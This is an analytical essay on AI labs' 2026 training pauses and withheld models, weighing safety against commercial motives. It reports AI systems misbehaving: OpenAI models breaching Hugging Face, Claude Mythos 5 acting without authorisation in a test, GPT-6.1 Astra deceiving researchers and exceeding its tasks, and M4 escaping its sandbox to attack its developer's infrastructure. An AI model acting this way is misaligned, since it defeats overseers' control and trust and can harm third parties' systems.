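| Anthropic | Summer | Training of unreleased models | The pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI | September | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
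| Anthropic | November | Training of its next frontier model | The new start date is in January 2027 |
| MiniMax | December | Some of M4's abilities, and its weights | The weights were still unpublished on 8 December |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. They had roughly two months' head start before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone on 9 June. Safeguards on Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model.

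The danger seems to have been at least partly real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice.

Withholding a model because it is too good at hacking is also effective advertising, and serving fewer customers saves computing power. The restriction doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Its revenue that quarter exceeded $11.5 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026).

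### The training pauses of the summer

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward) on its newest models for two weeks. It had resumed some of this work, but the largest planned runs were still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

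OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also gave a reason unrelated to the breach. Preliminary evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed its own pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. OpenAI set up monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes and stop the work automatically if they can't resolve the problem in that time. Both companies asked METR to review what had happened.

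Some commentators online suspected marketing, according to Liu. Others wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell a safety pause from a failed run. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look responsible.

The evidence for a safety motive is still fairly strong, because Hugging Face and the British institute had seen the incidents directly. OpenAI was also under pressure to speed up. Its revenue had grown 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion and some investors were disappointed. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes.

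A shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation for the August pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September. But it did so because customers were using Astra heavily, and Astra came out after the pause.

Altman had said in August that the pause would affect later releases more than the next one. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than four weeks after warning that the model might be Critical. It must have concluded either that Astra was below the Critical threshold or that its safeguards were good enough.

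### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

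On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest AI model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer for an upgrade.

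This is the clearest American case, because OpenAI had planned a launch and cancelled it after finding a specific problem. Cancelling was easier because GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and two smaller models had come out the week before. A model that lies and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel. A harder test of the company's priorities would be whether it shelved a model that worked perfectly for paying customers but could help someone make a pathogen.

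OpenAI may have paused training again that month. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) gives two machine-written summaries of an article in The Verge. Both describe a pause, but only one gives a date, 20 September, and says the pause also covered evaluations. 刘 reported that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. OpenAI could have meant this pause, the August one or both.

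### Anthropic's delay until January

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January instead, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

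Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay of its next model if it isn't satisfied by January. The company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and had limited the use of one model inside the company while testing continued. These measures address the fears about unreleased models that staff had described to reporters a week earlier.

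The six-week delay does not reduce Anthropic's immediate sales, because its current models stay on the market. But their successor will arrive later, and the more than 100 engineers whom Anthropic moved to safety are not doing their previous work. If Chinese developers are nine months behind, six weeks is about 15% of Anthropic's lead over them. OpenAI is much closer, so the delay could matter more in Anthropic's competition with it.

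Anthropic also had the money to wait. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company had listed on the stock market 11 days earlier and raised $81 billion. Anthropic announced the delay in an essay asking Congress for a law that would slow its competitors too, and a company can lobby for such a law more credibly if it has already slowed down.

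In the same essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. On 6 December, Amodei said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China.

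### MiniMax and M4

On 3 December, the day DeepSeek published its risk policy, MiniMax launched M4, which it describes as the most intelligent model it has trained. MiniMax normally publishes the weights of its main text models, but it delayed releasing M4's and removed some abilities from the public version.

The company's tests had turned up several worrying abilities, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*:

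- M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and that nobody was known to have broken.
- It found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software and fixed them.
- It combined flaws to escape from its sandbox (a closed test environment) and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its defences.

AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) reports that MiniMax's head of AI safety told the South China Morning Post that the broken algorithms had been submitted to NIST, the American standards agency. Many submissions never become standards, so this does not mean that M4 can read people's bank details. The escape from the sandbox is more worrying, because anyone who downloaded the weights could use the same ability against someone else's network.

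It is also uncertain which model did the codebreaking. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) credits MIM, a separate model that MiniMax has not released. CoinLab, a cryptocurrency site, is not an especially strong source, but TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) also describes an internal model. If CoinLab is right, MiniMax gave up less than it appears, because withholding a research model is a much smaller sacrifice than restricting a flagship.

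MiniMax may have had other motives. It had publicised its codebreaking results ten days before the launch, so it evidently saw them as good publicity. While the weights stay private, customers have to buy M4 from MiniMax. MiniMax also says M4 is unusually efficient on Huawei's chips, so the chip shortage may give it less reason than usual to let others run the model.

Government influence is also plausible, because MiniMax is offering the restricted abilities only to a few approved research institutions in China, and any government would be interested in a codebreaking tool. MiniMax cleared China's AI export checks in October, when an account linked to state television said companies could keep selling as usual (Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*), but M4 did not yet exist as a product. There is no public evidence that officials asked for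 the restrictions, and Ma's article in the state-run Global Times presents them as the company's own initiative.

The delay came at an awkward time for MiniMax, which was trying to win users. M4 had just restored the company's reputation after months of criticism over the pricing of its previous model, according to TMTPost's *M4给MiniMax续命*. If MiniMax later publishes weights with the dangerous abilities trained out, safety was probably its main concern, but a commercial explanation becomes more likely if it keeps M4 closed indefinitely.

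### Smaller limits at other Chinese companies

Thorbecke lists several recent steps by other Chinese developers. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with independent tests of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.

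Moonshot's step probably made its product less useful to some customers, because they use the same skills to defend software. Moonshot also had outside reasons to act, since Kimi K3 had done poorly in government tests of its safeguards and Americans had talked of sanctions.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 out of caution, but only briefly. It announced the model on 14 August and had published the weights by the end of the month. The reviews may have led to some changes, but later tests still found that the model had strong attack skills and weak safeguards.

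Alibaba's decision is the easiest to explain without citing safety, because the company sells access to its best models through its cloud business. DeepSeek has a detailed policy but has not yet publicly delayed a model because of it.

### Releases that went ahead

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, a day after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the lack of documentation. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after people had started using Grok 4. It had signed the Seoul Commitments and had a draft framework by then, and neither made it publish the results on time.

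Chinese companies have also often released strong open-weight models without publishing safety results at launch. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025 with a technical report that contained no tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. It published safety results in September, when the research appeared in Nature. DeepSeek released V3.2 later that year without mentioning any pre-release safety tests. Neither release was unusual, since only 3.6% of the Chinese releases in SemiAnalysis's count had published safety results. These cases are worse than Grok 4 in one respect, because DeepSeek could not recall its weights after release, while xAI could still add filters.

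OpenAI faced the same problem that summer with its first open-weight language model in years. In July 2025 Altman postponed the model for more safety tests, and OpenAI released it on 5 August. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published what it found. This is the closest American parallel to M4. OpenAI may also have had a competitive motive, because Moonshot released its strong open model Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the delay.

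### Did written frameworks cause these decisions?

| Decision | Relevant written rule | Did the rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | A framework that did not list cyberattacks among its main risks | Apparently not |
| OpenAI pauses training | The "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks | Possibly in part |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment standards | Unclear |
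| Anthropic delays pretraining | A promise to delay if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | No sign that it did |
| MiniMax restricts M4 | No published framework | No |

OpenAI's summer pause is the strongest candidate for a case in which a safety framework affected a company's decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. But Altman was already attributing the pause to the Hugging Face breach in July, before OpenAI published its evidence about Astra. The accident probably started the pause, and the threshold then gave the company a reason to hold back its largest runs. Even if a model had clearly crossed the threshold, managers would still have made the decision, because OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of their Safety Advisory Group.

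At Anthropic, by contrast, the decision to delay came first, and a rule may follow. Amodei calls the company's recent actions voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". An ad hoc decision is weak because a new chief executive, or the same one when business is worse, can decide differently.

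Frameworks may still matter indirectly, because a company that has promised to test for severe risks has to employ testers and give them access to models before launch. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only because someone had tested whether it deceived people. But MiniMax found M4's abilities without a published framework, so a company doesn't need one to run such tests.

### The delays nobody hears about

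Outsiders learn about most of these decisions because the companies choose to announce them. By announcing a delay, a company signals to customers that its model is powerful and that it is a responsible developer. It has little reason to publicise a delay that exposes careless training, and outsiders won't notice a delay if the launch date was never made public.

Differences in what companies disclose can badly distort a comparison between countries. Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each delay ten models for safety reasons. The American company announces eight of the delays because its investors like to hear about caution. The Chinese company announces one because it worries about alarming regulators. Outsiders would count eight delays against one, although both companies delayed the same number of models.

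Mislabelling inflates the count. If Alder also postpones nine launches because of ordinary bugs and blames safety for four of them, a third of its 12 announced safety delays would be false. The summer pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra are stronger evidence than M4 because they have outside confirmation, while almost everything known about M4 comes from MiniMax.

### What the decisions say about commitments

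Signing a pledge doesn't predict these decisions well in either country. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed at Seoul, yet xAI launched Grok 4 without documentation. MiniMax also signed and broke its promise to publish a framework, but then withheld the weights of its best model. Moonshot is not known to have signed either pledge, but it still reduced its model's cyber abilities.

The timing suggests causes other than the companies' pledges. Companies signed the two pledges in 2024 and early 2025, but there was little visible restraint in China for more than a year afterwards. The Chinese restrictions all came between August and December 2026, when the models had become good enough at hacking to worry their makers, Xi Jinping had spoken about loss of control, and Beijing was proposing export controls. The American training pauses followed accidents that outsiders had witnessed.

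DeepSeek could provide a better test than any of these cases because it wrote its rules in advance. If its next model matches the best open-weight model at cyberattacks, its policy requires a red-line analysis and a committee vote before the company releases the weights. If DeepSeek then delayed the release and gave its reasons on the model card, that would be the first public case of a Chinese company holding back a release under its own framework.
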